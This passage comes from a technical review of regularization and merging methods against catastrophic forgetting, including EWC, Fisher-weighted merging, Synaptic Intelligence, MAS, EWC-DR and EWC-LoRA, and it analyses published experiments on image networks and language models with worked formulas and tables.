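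The largest Fisher value in the network therefore limits λ for every weight. If the largest is 1,000 and a typical one is 0.01, then even at the highest stable λ, each step moves a typical weight only 0.002% of the way back to the anchor. This is appropriate if the Fisher values are accurate. But Lubana and colleagues found that EWC gave much lower average importance to the later layers of their network, and they cite earlier evidence that changes in those layers cause most of the forgetting.

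One remedy is to cap the importance values so that ηλF_i never exceeds 1. This made training stable in their experiments, but a weight at the cap never gets more than one gradient step away from the anchor, so it hardly learns. The other remedy is to take a gradient step without the penalty and then merge the result with the anchor. The anchor's share in the merge depends on how important each weight is to the old tasks relative to the new one. This share always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the learning rate, and the method has no λ to tune.

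### Fisher-weighted merging

Developers can also apply importance weights in a single merge after ordinary finetuning. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, start from the same Bayesian picture as EWC. They represent each model by a Gaussian distribution centered on its weights and look for the weights that are most probable under all the Gaussians together. If every Gaussian is equally wide in all directions, the answer is a plain average. If the diagonal Fisher information sets the widths, the answer for an anchor A and a finetuned model B is

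merged_i = (λF_A,i θ_A,i + F_B,i θ_B,i) / (λF_A,i + F_B,i)

F_A measures how important each weight is to the old task, evaluated at the anchor, and F_B measures how important it is to the new task, evaluated at the finetuned weights. Each merged weight lies closer to the model whose task depends on it more. λ sets the overall influence of the anchor, as in EWC.

For quadratic losses, this merge gives exactly the EWC solution. Suppose that the weights don't interact, that the Fisher values equal the curvatures and that free finetuning reaches the new task's optimum, θ_B. EWC then minimizes

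Σ_i ½F_B,i(θ_i − θ_B,i)² + Σ_i (λ/2)F_A,i(θ_i − θ_A,i)²

Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives the merging formula above. In the two-weight example, where the new task's Fisher values are both 1, the merge with λ = 1 gives (0.10, 0.91), the same weights that EWC reached by training.

Plain interpolation keeps the same fraction of each weight's change. At α = 0.36 it gives the same weights as the uniform L2 penalty of 1.77, so it matches EWC's new-task loss, but its old-task loss is 0.59, compared with 0.09 for EWC. Interpolation and the L2 penalty give the same result here because the new task is equally sensitive to both weights. If the new task were more sensitive to one weight, the L2 penalty would keep a larger fraction of that weight's change.

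Fisher-weighted merging lets developers try many values of λ after one finetuning run, while EWC needs a new run for each value. But merging approximates the losses of both tasks, while EWC approximates only the old task's loss and trains on the new task's actual loss. The merge treats the new task's loss as quadratic around θ_B, and this approximation has to hold as far away as the merged weights. It becomes riskier the further finetuning without a penalty moves the model. Matena and Raffel restrict their method to models with the same initialization because the Fisher information describes the loss only near the weights where it was measured.

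The formula also runs into numerical problems when a weight has almost no importance in either model, because it then divides one tiny number by another. Matena and Raffel use the value from one designated model in such cases. They found that the choice made little difference, as expected for weights that hardly affect the output.

In their test closest to anchoring, they merged an ImageNet image classifier with versions of it finetuned on other image collections. At the mixing weight that gave the best average accuracy on those collections, Fisher-weighted merging was about 1% more accurate on ImageNet than plain averaging. The Fisher values may not be the best weights for merging, though. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced them with the running squared gradients that some optimizers already keep during training. These estimates take less compute, and they worked considerably better than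 the Fisher values for merging models finetuned on eight datasets. The advantage could disappear if the models had not been finetuned for long enough.

### Where repeated merging settles

Kleiman and colleagues also merge during training. After a fixed number of steps, they replace the current weights with an average of those weights and the anchor, usually weighted equally. A single weight with a quadratic loss shows where this process leads.

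Put the anchor at 0 and the new task's optimum at 1, and let c be the curvature of the new task's loss. Each plain step multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by 1 − ηc. After k steps, the remaining fraction of that distance is

q = (1 − ηc)^k

If the weight starts a cycle at x, it reaches 1 − q(1 − x) before the merge, and the merge halves this value. The process has settled when the weight after the merge is again x:

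x = ½[1 − q(1 − x)]

x = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

If training almost reaches the optimum between merges, q is close to 0 and the weight settles at ½, where a single merge at the end would also put it. A weight that makes little progress between merges has q close to 1 and stays near the anchor. The result therefore depends on how fast training on the new task moves each weight. The table shows two weights with new-task curvatures of 1 and 0.01, trained at a learning rate of 0.1.

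| Steps between merges | Quickly learned weight | Slowly learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

More frequent merging holds both quickly and slowly learned weights closer to the anchor, but it affects the slowly learned ones first. An L2 penalty has a similar effect, since a weight then moves only c / (c + λ) of the way from the anchor to the optimum, where c is the curvature of the loss for that weight and λ is the penalty strength. For slowly learned weights, averaging equally with the anchor every k steps acts like a penalty of strength 1 / (ηk), where η is the learning rate, so merging twice as often is like doubling λ.

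This can be a good tradeoff. Suppose the old task has a curvature of 1 for both weights. Merging every 100 steps gives a loss of about 0.13 on each task. Training to the new task's optimum and then merging once at α = 0.5 gives nearly the same new-task loss but an old-task loss of 0.25. Frequent merging prevents a change to the slowly learned weight that would have harmed the old task and barely helped the new one.

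A shorter run gives much of the same benefit. Training for 100 steps and merging once leaves the two weights at 0.50 and 0.05, with almost the same losses as repeated merging. In this simple model, the main difference is that repeated merging can continue indefinitely without the slow weight drifting. A test of repeated merging should therefore compare it with a shorter run as well as a full-length one.

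Unlike EWC, repeated merging uses no information about which weights matter for the old task. It favors changes that training on the new task makes quickly, even if those changes do the most damage to old-task performance. In the original two-weight example, where training on the new task fits both weights at the same speed, repeated merging gives the same trade-off as plain interpolation, which is much worse than EWC's.

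Kleiman and colleagues' distance measurements suggest that real finetuning is closer to the slow case. One merge at the end left Pythia at a distance of 45.5 from its maths checkpoint. If the model learned everything quickly, merging more often would barely change that distance. If all the weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, merging after every half, quarter or tenth of the run would leave distances of about 34, 21 and 9. The measured distances were 35, 24 and 11.

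### Overadaptation

In all these quadratic examples, moving back towards the anchor worsens performance on the new task. Hao, Pan and colleagues (ICML 2025) report in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* that merging with the base can also improve performance on the new task. They finetuned three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on a set of instructions and answers, and GPT-4 graded the models' conversations on a ten-point scale. Even when training had included an L2 penalty towards the base, merging raised the scores by 0.07 to 0.24 points. They call the underlying problem overadaptation, meaning that finetuning fits the noise in a dataset as well as the task.

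Suppose that, for a single weight, the squared distance from the anchor to the new task's true optimum averages 1, and that finetuning finds this optimum plus a random error whose square also averages 1. The anchor and the finetuned weight then have the same expected squared error. The anchor's error is bias, because the anchor lacks the change that the new task needs, and the finetuned weight's error is variance, because it depends on random variation in the dataset. Merging, which moves a fraction α of the way from the anchor to the finetuned weight, gives an expected squared error of (1 − α)² + α², which is 0.5 at α = 0.5. An L2 penalty that moves the weight halfway gives the same error, so this example doesn't favor merging over a penalty.

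Hao and colleagues argue that merging has an advantage when there are many weights. Their proof concerns linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, with more weights than training examples. They justify the linear model by assuming that finetuning moves a network's weights only slightly, so that its output is approximately linear in the change. Their other main assumptions are:

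- The true weights for the two tasks share a common part and differ by independent random amounts of the same typical size for every weight.
- The base model fits the old task's data exactly. Finetuning without a penalty finds the closest weights to the base that fit the new data exactly, including the noise.
- The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many. The new task uses only some of the weak directions, more than there are training examples but of the same order.
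- The noise in the new data is comparable in size to the differences between the tasks.

Under the third assumption, overfitting is worse in finetuning than in pretraining, because the noise in the new task's data spreads over far fewer directions. The noise in the old data spreads over so many directions that it does little harm.

The results depend on a particular penalty strength:

λ′ = noise variance / (number of examples × variance of the task difference per weight)

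With high probability, any L2 penalty up to 2λ′ gives a lower new-task error than no penalty. When the penalty is weaker than λ′, merging the trained model with the base lowers the new-task error further if α is in a suitable range below 1. For penalties up to 2λ′, merging with α in a suitable range also lowers the sum of the old-task and new-task errors.

In Hao and colleagues' proof, merging improves performance on the new task only when the penalty was too weak. At λ′, the penalty balances bias and variance, and their formula gives a best mixing weight of 1, which means no merging. For the new task, the proof therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that merging is more effective than regularization.

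The result for the two tasks together is stronger, because merging helps even when the penalty is λ′. An L2 penalty mainly limits changes that the new data determine poorly. But in this model the old task is as sensitive as the new one to the directions that finetuning changes, so the best compromise also gives up part of the well-determined changes. At λ′, the formulas give a best mixing weight of one half for the sum. The theorem doesn't cover uniform penalties above 2λ′, or EWC, which could use the old task's sensitivity directly.

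If the linear model describes the language-model experiments fairly well, the gains from merging suggest that the L2 penalties were weaker than ideal. Testing this would require a sweep over λ to see whether a stronger penalty alone could match the merged models' scores.

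## Experiments on small networks: what the penalty saves and costs

Small networks train quickly, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and change one factor at a time. EWC clearly reduces forgetting in most of these experiments. How much forgetting it prevents and how much it reduces performance on the new task depend on the tasks, how the experimenters compute importance, and the value of λ.

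### Permuted MNIST

The earliest evidence for EWC came from MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made a series of tasks from it. For each task, they rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors, so each task is as hard for it as the original, but needs a different solution.

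With plain training, accuracy on task A fell as soon as training on task B began, and it kept falling. A uniform L2 penalty towards the anchor prevented much of this decline, but the network couldn't learn task B properly. EWC kept accuracy on task A high and still let the network learn tasks B and C.

This comparison doesn't show how large EWC's advantage over a uniform penalty is. Kirkpatrick and colleagues plot one curve for each method, and their list of settings for the MNIST experiments doesn't include λ. Measuring the gap between the two penalties' trade-off curves would require a sweep over λ for each.

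EWC should have an advantage when tasks rely on different weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much they did by comparing the Fisher information for pairs of tasks, layer by layer. Tasks that differed only in an 8-by-8 square of pixels relied on similar weights at every depth. When almost the whole image differed, the tasks relied on largely different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output, presumably because the ten digit labels stayed the same. Permuted MNIST is therefore a favorable test for EWC.

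In a longer test with ten tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with plain training with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They tried 50 combinations of settings. EWC's error rate grew only modestly over the sequence, while the dropout baseline got steadily worse. To give dropout the best chance, they stopped training on a task once the average error over all tasks so far had risen for more than five steps in a row. That rule requires validation data from the old tasks, which developers may not have in real sequential finetuning.

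### Ten Atari games in one network

The Atari experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the points it scores instead of from labeled examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues started with 19 games, each of which a network could play at human level when trained on that game alone. They drew ten sets of ten games and trained four networks on each set. Each network played one game at a time in random order and returned to the same games later. A score of 0 on a game meant random play and 1 meant human level, with each game capped at 1, so the highest possible total was 10.

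Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1, and the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, it learned several, but its total was lower than that of ten separate networks. The total doesn't separate the shortfall caused by forgetting from the shortfall caused by learning new games less well. The cap on each game's score also hides some losses, since a network that fell from five times human level to human level would keep its full score.

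Other parts of the setup also helped EWC. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, including a few reserved for each game, and it kept a separate short-term memory of recent play for each game. Another component identified the game being played, and supplying the game's identity directly brought only a modest improvement. The penalty began to protect a game only after 20 million frames of play, and the scores with and without EWC separated when protected games were played again. The experiment shows that EWC can preserve skills between practice sessions in a difficult setting, but it does not show that the penalty could do so without these additions.

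### The noise test

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that inaccurate importance values caused part of the shortfall. To check, they trained a network on a single game, such as Breakout, added random noise to its weights while it played and recorded how its score fell as the noise grew. They used three kinds of noise:

- noise of the same size on every weight
- noise that was larger on weights with low Fisher values, which imitates the changes that EWC allows
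- noise only in directions where, according to the Fisher information, changes have no effect on the output.

Noise matched to the Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the values contain useful information about which weights matter. But noise in the supposedly irrelevant directions, which should have done no harm, did as much harm as the noise matched to the Fisher values. The pattern was the same whichever game the network had learned.

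One likely reason is that the Fisher information measures only the effect of very small changes to the weights. If a neuron is inactive on every sampled screen, the gradients for its incoming weights are zero, and so are their Fisher values. A large enough change to those weights could still activate the neuron and alter the output.

EWC puts no limit on how far weights with a Fisher value of zero can drift, and a larger λ doesn't help because it multiplies that zero. Adding a small constant to every Fisher value would restrain these weights, much like the prior term that EWC drops.

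### Measuring the cost to the new task

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at EPFL, repeated the MNIST experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. EWC again protected the first task best. They report that performance on later tasks sometimes dropped slightly, but don't say by how much. Their accuracy didn't fully match the original results, which they attribute to possible differences in tuning, network design or computing resources.

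Permuted MNIST caused little forgetting in their network even without a penalty. Over ten tasks, EWC was clearly better than plain training only on the first task, not on the overall average. The difference was larger when the tasks were digits rotated by 0° to 90° in steps of 10°. Under the original early-stopping rule, most tasks got only about two epochs (passes through the data), because forgetting on old tasks ended the run. This rule limits forgetting by itself and cuts short training on the new task, so they repeated the comparison with a fixed ten epochs.

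Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) measured both sides of the trade-off in *Memory Aware Synapses*. They finetuned AlexNet, an image classifier pretrained on a large collection of photographs, on sequences of two tasks that involved recognizing flowers, birds or indoor scenes. The table shows their results averaged over four such sequences. The uniform-penalty method trains with an L2 penalty and then averages the models from the two tasks. The methods in the last two rows replace the Fisher information with other measures of importance.

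| Method | Fall in accuracy on the first task (points) | Accuracy on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 9.6 | 55.4% |
| Uniform penalty, then averaging | 2.6 | 52.2% |
| EWC | 1.2 | 53.4% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 1.7 | 53.6% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 0.8 | 53.1% |

EWC raised the score on the old task by 8.4 points and lowered it on the new one by 2.0. It also did better on both tasks than the uniform penalty with averaging, which is stronger evidence for importance weighting than the original MNIST curves. The new-task score fell by about three points when the network learned birds second, but did not fall when it went from flowers to scenes.

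These figures depend on λ, which Aljundi and colleagues set to the largest value that still gave acceptable performance on the new task. They also gave the network a separate output layer for each task and selected the matching layer during testing. The experiment therefore doesn't cover cases where a network must infer the task from the input.

### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

Computing the exact Fisher information requires a separate gradient for every possible label of every training example. Van de Ven compared it with four versions that need less computation on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. The network started from random weights, had a separate output layer for each task and received the task identity with each test image. Each figure in the table is an average over 30 runs at the best λ for that version.

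| Version | Gradients it squares | Final accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every label, weighted by its predicted probability | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | The same, for a random sample of the data | 84.6% | 668 |
| Sampled | One label per example, drawn from the network's predictions | 83.8% | 817 |
| Empirical | The true label only | 83.3% | 817 |
| Batched | The combined gradient of 128 examples, using true labels | 83.4% | 667 |
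| No EWC | None | 69.5% | 627 |

All five versions raise accuracy by about 14 or 15 points. The standard errors are around 0.7 points, so the exact version's 1.6-point lead over the empirical one is suggestive but not conclusive. Computing the exact values for only 500 examples gives nearly the same accuracy and adds very little time. On an easier test made from MNIST, all five reach about 99%, compared with 85% without EWC.

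The best values of λ differed far more than the accuracies. On the MNIST test, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. The shortcuts change the scale of the Fisher values. In the earlier yes-or-no classifier, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.99 and the input is 1, the exact value is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Using only the true label gives 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundredth as large.

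Averaging gradients across examples before squaring can shrink the values further, because gradients of opposite sign cancel. For example, the squares of +1 and −1 average 1, but the square of their average is 0. For 128 unrelated gradients that are zero on average, the square of the average is typically about 1/128 of the average square.

Someone who combines λ from one paper with Fisher code from another can apply a penalty hundreds of times too weak or too strong. A penalty that is too weak barely reduces forgetting compared with plain training, and one that is too strong prevents the network from learning the new task. Either error makes EWC a poor baseline, so a new method will look better against it than it should.

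Van de Ven warns against borrowing λ for this reason, and thinks better Fisher calculations could improve many published EWC results. Papers rarely describe their method for computing the Fisher information. Two popular code libraries for continual learning, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched version, so it is probably the most common in the literature.

### Importance without the Fisher information

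Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measure importance during training instead of afterwards. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) gives each weight credit for its share of the fall in the loss. At each step, this share is approximately the weight's change multiplied by the negative of its gradient. The method adds up these contributions and divides by the square of the weight's total movement:

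importance_i = Σ over steps (−gradient_i × change_i) / (total movement_i² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. For a single weight with a quadratic loss of curvature h, moving a distance d to the minimum lowers the loss by ½hd². Dividing by d² gives ½h, and multiplying this by the squared drift from the anchor recovers the old task's loss exactly. In this ideal case, SI gives the same penalty as the EWC derivation.

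SI has no separate calculation at the end of a task, but it needs a record of the training, which is a problem when the anchor is a model that someone else pretrained. Aljundi and colleagues also point out that SI underestimates the importance of a pretrained weight when finetuning relies heavily on it without moving it much. SI remains in use, and *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* sets negative importance values to zero so that a new task can't reduce the protection carried over from earlier ones.

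Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), the measure Aljundi and colleagues proposed, is computed on a trained network. For each input, it measures how much the squared length of the network's output vector changes when each weight changes slightly. A weight's importance is the average size of that effect across inputs. MAS needs no labels, so developers can use whatever data best represents the abilities they want to keep.

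Protecting less of the old task can leave more room for the new one. In a sequence of eight image tasks, Aljundi and colleagues computed importance from a single kind of flower instead of the whole flower task. Forgetting was 2% on that kind of flower and 8% on the whole flower task. Accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when they protected everything. A penalty that barely lowers accuracy on new tasks over a sequence of two can therefore lower it much more over a long sequence.

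Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, although the three measures of importance seem quite different. SI does so because its estimate is biased. It uses the same batch of examples to choose a step and to measure how much the step helped, so random noise in the gradient is multiplied by itself, and the square always adds to the total. In Benzing's experiments, this bias was five to six times larger than the quantity SI was designed to measure.

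The bias was the useful part of SI. On a sequence of tasks using small photographs, ordinary SI reached 74.4% accuracy, SI without the bias reached 72.5%, and the bias alone reached 75.1%. Larger batches have less gradient noise, and with batches of 2,048 examples ordinary SI fell to 70.0%, while a version that estimated the square root of the Fisher information directly stayed at 74.4%.

Taking the square root of the Fisher values reduces the differences between weights without removing them. In the earlier two-weight example, the values of 9 and 0.1 become 3 and 0.32. These rougher importance values still give most of EWC's benefit. When λ is adjusted to give the same new-task loss of 0.41, the old-task loss is 0.14, compared with 0.09 for EWC and 0.59 for a uniform penalty.

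In Benzing's tests, EWC, SI and MAS scored within about 0.2 points of one another on permuted MNIST and 1.3 points on the photographs. Kutalev (2022), in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, found correlations above 0.75 between the three measures in every layer of a small MNIST network. A fourth measure, based on the total signal passing through each weight, had correlations with them ranging from about 0.6 near the input to below zero at the output. Kutalev nevertheless reports that it prevents forgetting roughly as well as the others. Permuted MNIST may be too easy a test to distinguish good importance values from mediocre ones.

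### Confident networks and logit reversal

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) report far larger differences between importance measures. They argue that EWC fails because the Fisher information is almost zero when a network is confident in its correct answers.

A classifier computes a score z_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

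p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The gradient of the usual loss with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a weight that connects a feature h to logit k, the gradient is (p_k − y_k) × h. EWC squares this gradient and averages it over the data. When the correct class has a probability close to 1, the differences p_k − y_k are all close to 0, so the squares are tiny. The gradients for earlier layers are computed from the same differences, so they shrink too.

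Liu and Chang's remedy, EWC-DR (for "done right"), reverses the sign of every logit when computing importance. The correct class usually has the highest logit, so the reversal gives it a probability near zero. Its gradient is then close to 1 in size, and the weights that support the correct answer get high importance. Training on the next task uses the normal logits and a penalty based on these importance values.

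For example, suppose a network has ten classes, with a logit of 8 for the correct class and 0 for each of the others. The correct class then has a probability of 0.997. The table gives the importance of an output weight for this one input when the feature h equals 1.

| Weight leads to | Fisher from the true label | Exact Fisher | Reversed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct class | 0.000009 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
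| Each wrong class | 0.0000001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |

Liu and Chang analyze the version of the Fisher information that uses only true labels, where the problem is worst. The exact Fisher value for the correct class is about 330 times larger, but it also shrinks towards zero as confidence grows, so using it would reduce the problem without solving it.

Much of the shrinkage is only a matter of scale. Reversal makes the true-label values about 110,000 times larger, but in both columns the correct class has 81 times the importance of each wrong one, so a larger λ would have the same effect for this input. Across a whole dataset, however, λ can't change which examples count most. Most of the importance comes from the few inputs on which the network is unsure or wrong, unless reversal is used to make confident examples count as well.

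Reversal also changes which wrong classes get protection. The reversed probabilities add up to 1, and the largest goes to the class with the lowest original logit. If one of the wrong classes in the example has a logit of −4 instead of 0, its importance rises to 0.76, although its real probability is negligible. Liu and Chang's formula can therefore overprotect weights that lead to strongly negative logits, which is the same criticism they make of MAS.

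A low Fisher value for a confident network is consistent with the Bayesian derivation, because the old task's loss is almost flat at that point. A small change in the weights barely affects a probability of 0.997. Performance on the old task is at risk when training on the next task moves the weights beyond the flat region, which is the same limitation seen in the noise test. Reversal may help, but it gives up the Bayesian interpretation and has to be justified by its results. The network never minimized the reversed loss, so squared gradients of that loss don't estimate the curvature of the old task's loss.

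In one test, a network learned 50 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then ten tasks of five new classes each. It had to choose among all 100 classes without knowing which task an image came from. Final accuracy was 5.8% with EWC and 58.9% with EWC-DR. A network that recognized only the five newest classes would score at most 5%, so EWC had kept almost nothing from earlier tasks. EWC-DR must have learned some of the new classes, since perfect accuracy on the original 50 would give only 50%. When all ten tasks had ten classes each, the gain was smaller, from 10.6% to 35.0%.

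EWC-DR also compared well with rehearsal on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It averaged 60.9% accuracy over a similar sequence, while iCaRL, an older rehearsal method that stored 20 images of each old class, averaged 54.2%. Newer methods that store no images did slightly better than EWC-DR, and Liu and Chang don't present it as the state of the art.

The comparison with ordinary EWC is less convincing because the baseline may have had an unsuitable λ. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that use the batched Fisher. They report a sweep over λ for EWC-DR but not for EWC, and EWC-DR did best at around 10,000 to 20,000. The missing sweep could matter because the two methods gave importance values of very different sizes in the output layer. For images of one class, the total importance of the weights leading to that class was 0.219 under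 EWC and 41.38 under EWC-DR, about 190 times as much. That class had 56% of the total importance across the five measured classes under EWC and 62% under EWC-DR, so the two methods distributed importance fairly similarly.

Benzing computed MAS from the output probabilities, whose gradients also vanish when the network is confident. The published MAS code uses the logits, which avoid this problem, but both versions performed equally well in Benzing's experiments. Vanishing gradients therefore can't have mattered much on those benchmarks, though they could matter more when the network has to choose among the classes of all tasks, as in Liu and Chang's image tests. Running ordinary EWC with values of λ hundreds of times larger would help separate the effect of reversal from that of a stronger penalty.

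Liu and Chang also finetuned ViLT, a pretrained model that combines images and text, on four tasks in turn. In the second task, NLVR2, the model judges whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy on NLVR2 was about 73% after training with either method, but by the end of the sequence it had fallen to 52.1% with EWC and 66.5% with EWC-DR. Accuracy on the first task, answering questions about images, fell from about 68% to 18.7% with EWC and 33.6% with EWC-DR.

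The two methods had almost identical accuracy on each new task (59.3% and 59.4% on the last), so EWC-DR retained more from earlier tasks while learning new ones about as well. But a stronger penalty might have given ordinary EWC some of the same improvement, especially since Liu and Chang took their training settings from an earlier benchmark. Even with EWC-DR, the model lost half of its original accuracy on the first task.

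### Interactions between weights and the rank-1 Fisher

All these measures assign one importance value to each weight and ignore interactions between weights. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) computed the full Fisher matrix for a small diffusion model, a type of model that generates images by learning to remove noise. The diagonal approximation, which ignores these interactions, had an error nearly as large as the matrix itself.

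At high noise levels, the gradients for different images lie almost along a single line. One direction then describes most of the Fisher matrix, which mathematicians call a rank-1 structure. Wang and colleagues replace EWC's separate penalties with one for movement in that direction:

penalty = (λ/2) × c × [μ · (θ − θ_A)]²

Here μ is the average gradient on the old task, c is a scaling factor, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and summing the results. The method stores one number per weight for μ, as the diagonal Fisher does. It also handles the earlier example in which the old task depended only on the sum of two weights. If μ has equal values for both weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount incurs no penalty, but raising both does.

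Wang and colleagues tested the penalties on sequences of image-generation tasks. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones; lower scores are better. Neither penalty worked well alone. In a sequence of 20 ImageNet tasks, training on later tasks raised the FID on earlier ones by an average of 34 points with the diagonal penalty and 41 with the rank-1 penalty.

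The rank-1 penalty did help when combined with replay, in which the old model generates images and the new model learns to match its outputs on them. FID rose by 15 points with this combination, compared with 46 for replay alone and 26 for replay with the diagonal penalty. The final average FID was 49 for replay with the rank-1 penalty, 69 for replay alone and 74 for replay with the diagonal penalty. Adding the diagonal penalty to replay made the final images worse on all four datasets tested.

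Wang and colleagues report only one penalty strength, 15,000, which may have suited the rank-1 version better than the diagonal one. The weak results without replay suggest that improving the Fisher estimate isn't enough by itself. A rank-1 penalty constrains only one direction for each old task, and even small curvature in the other directions can add up to substantial forgetting. Their own explanation is that training on separate tasks can lead to solutions that don't overlap, in which case replay is needed to steer the model towards weights that suit both.

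## Experiments on language models trained with a weight penalty

EWC is harder to apply to a large language model than to a small image network, because it uses extra memory for every weight and requires data from the old task, which developers often don't have. Researchers have adapted the method to address both problems, so results on language models often come from variants of EWC.

### Memory and missing data

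A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes per weight. Finetuning with Adam also stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to 56 GB at the same precision. EWC adds 14 GB for the anchor and 14 GB for the Fisher values, for a total of 84 GB. A uniform L2 penalty adds only the anchor, for a total of 70 GB.

LoRA avoids the need for a second copy of the weights, because its frozen original weights can serve as the anchor and its additional weights directly give the drift from that anchor. *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023) rewrote EWC's penalty in terms of these additional weights to teach household planning to models with up to 13 billion weights on a single graphics card. Combining LoRA with EWC also reduced forgetting further.

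Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, 2026) keep the anchor in main memory and copy it to the graphics card one layer at a time. This made training 1–2% slower. However, their training method spends most of its time testing models and rarely updates the weights, so the slowdown could be larger with ordinary gradient steps.

A harder problem is that the original pretraining data is typically unavailable, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*. They use public text in its place. EWC needs a similar substitute to protect a pretrained model, and the choice matters because EWC protects the abilities the model uses on the substitute data. A benchmark used to compute the Fisher values is therefore a poor test of whether the model has kept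 its other abilities.

### Teaching Gemma 2 Lithuanian

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Full-Parameter Continual Pre-Training of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all 2 billion weights of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model while training it on a new task, next-token prediction on Lithuanian web text. They computed the Fisher values from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, using only the true labels. They trained the model once without EWC and once at each of five values of λ between 100 and 10¹², then tested it on seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian.

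Without EWC, accuracy dropped sharply and ended below the original model's on most benchmarks. EWC reduced forgetting on all seven English benchmarks. At the largest λ, the model scored almost the same as before training, which suggests it had barely changed.

MMLU was one of the seven benchmarks, so its result provides little evidence about abilities that the Fisher data didn't cover. GSM8K is a better test. The Lithuanian web text contains little maths, and the model lost much of its mathematical ability without EWC but kept it with λ between about 1,000 and 10⁹. GSM8K isn't completely independent of MMLU, though, because MMLU includes school maths.

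It is less clear how much EWC hinders learning of the new task. For λ between 100 and 10⁹, Šliogeris and colleagues found higher Lithuanian benchmark scores with EWC than without it, and they suggest that EWC may help with learning the new task. But these benchmarks also test reasoning and knowledge, so a model that retains its arithmetic skills can score better on Lithuanian maths problems even if it has learned less Lithuanian.

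They also used a larger Lithuanian model to measure how predictable Gemma's answers were. The answers were quite predictable for λ below 10⁹ and became less so as λ increased further, so only a very strong penalty seems to have harmed Gemma's Lithuanian. Gemma's loss on unseen Lithuanian web text would have been a more direct measure, but they don't report it.

The useful range of λ covers about seven orders of magnitude. This may be because Fisher values differ enormously between weights, so each increase in λ restrains another group of weights while leaving the rest fairly free. The experiment didn't include a uniform penalty for comparison, so it can't show how much the Fisher values contributed.

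### Measuring importance for a low-rank update

LoRA represents the change to a layer's weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W = W_0 + AB

The rank is the number of columns in A and rows in B. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have about 66,000 entries at rank 8. EWC can measure importance either for the entries of A and B or for the weights in W.

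Penalizing changes to A and B separately is simpler, but the network's output depends on these matrices only through their product. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with A = 2 and B = 3. Changing them to 3 and 2 leaves the product at 6, so the network behaves exactly as before. Changing them to 3 and 4 doubles the product. If both numbers have the same importance, the total penalty is the same for either change.

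Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, instead penalize the product, in a method called EWC-LoRA:

L(A, B) = L_new(A, B) + (λ/2) Σ_ij F_ij [(AB)_ij]²

F_ij is the importance of one weight in the full matrix. Each task begins with A at zero, so the product AB is also zero. After training, the method updates a running total of Fisher values for the full matrix, as online EWC does, with γ = 0.9. It then adds AB to the frozen weights and uses the result as the anchor for the next task.

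The method stores no separate anchor, but it still needs a Fisher value for every full weight that LoRA changes. On an image network, it used about 24 GB of memory, compared with 18 GB for plain LoRA, and training took almost the same time. The network has about 86 million weights, whose Fisher values would fill roughly a third of a gigabyte, so most of the extra memory was presumably used for the full-size products of the LoRA matrices and their gradients.

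Zheng and colleagues compared several penalties on this network as it learned 100 classes of small photographs in ten tasks. In the table, retention is the share of each old task's best accuracy that remains at the end, averaged over the old tasks. New-task performance is the accuracy on a task immediately after learning it, divided by the accuracy of a model finetuned on that task alone.

| Penalty | Final accuracy | Retention | New-task performance |
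|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 87.6% | 98.9% |
| Uniform | 83.0% | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| Fisher computed once, before the first task | 83.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Separate Fisher values for A and B | 86.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

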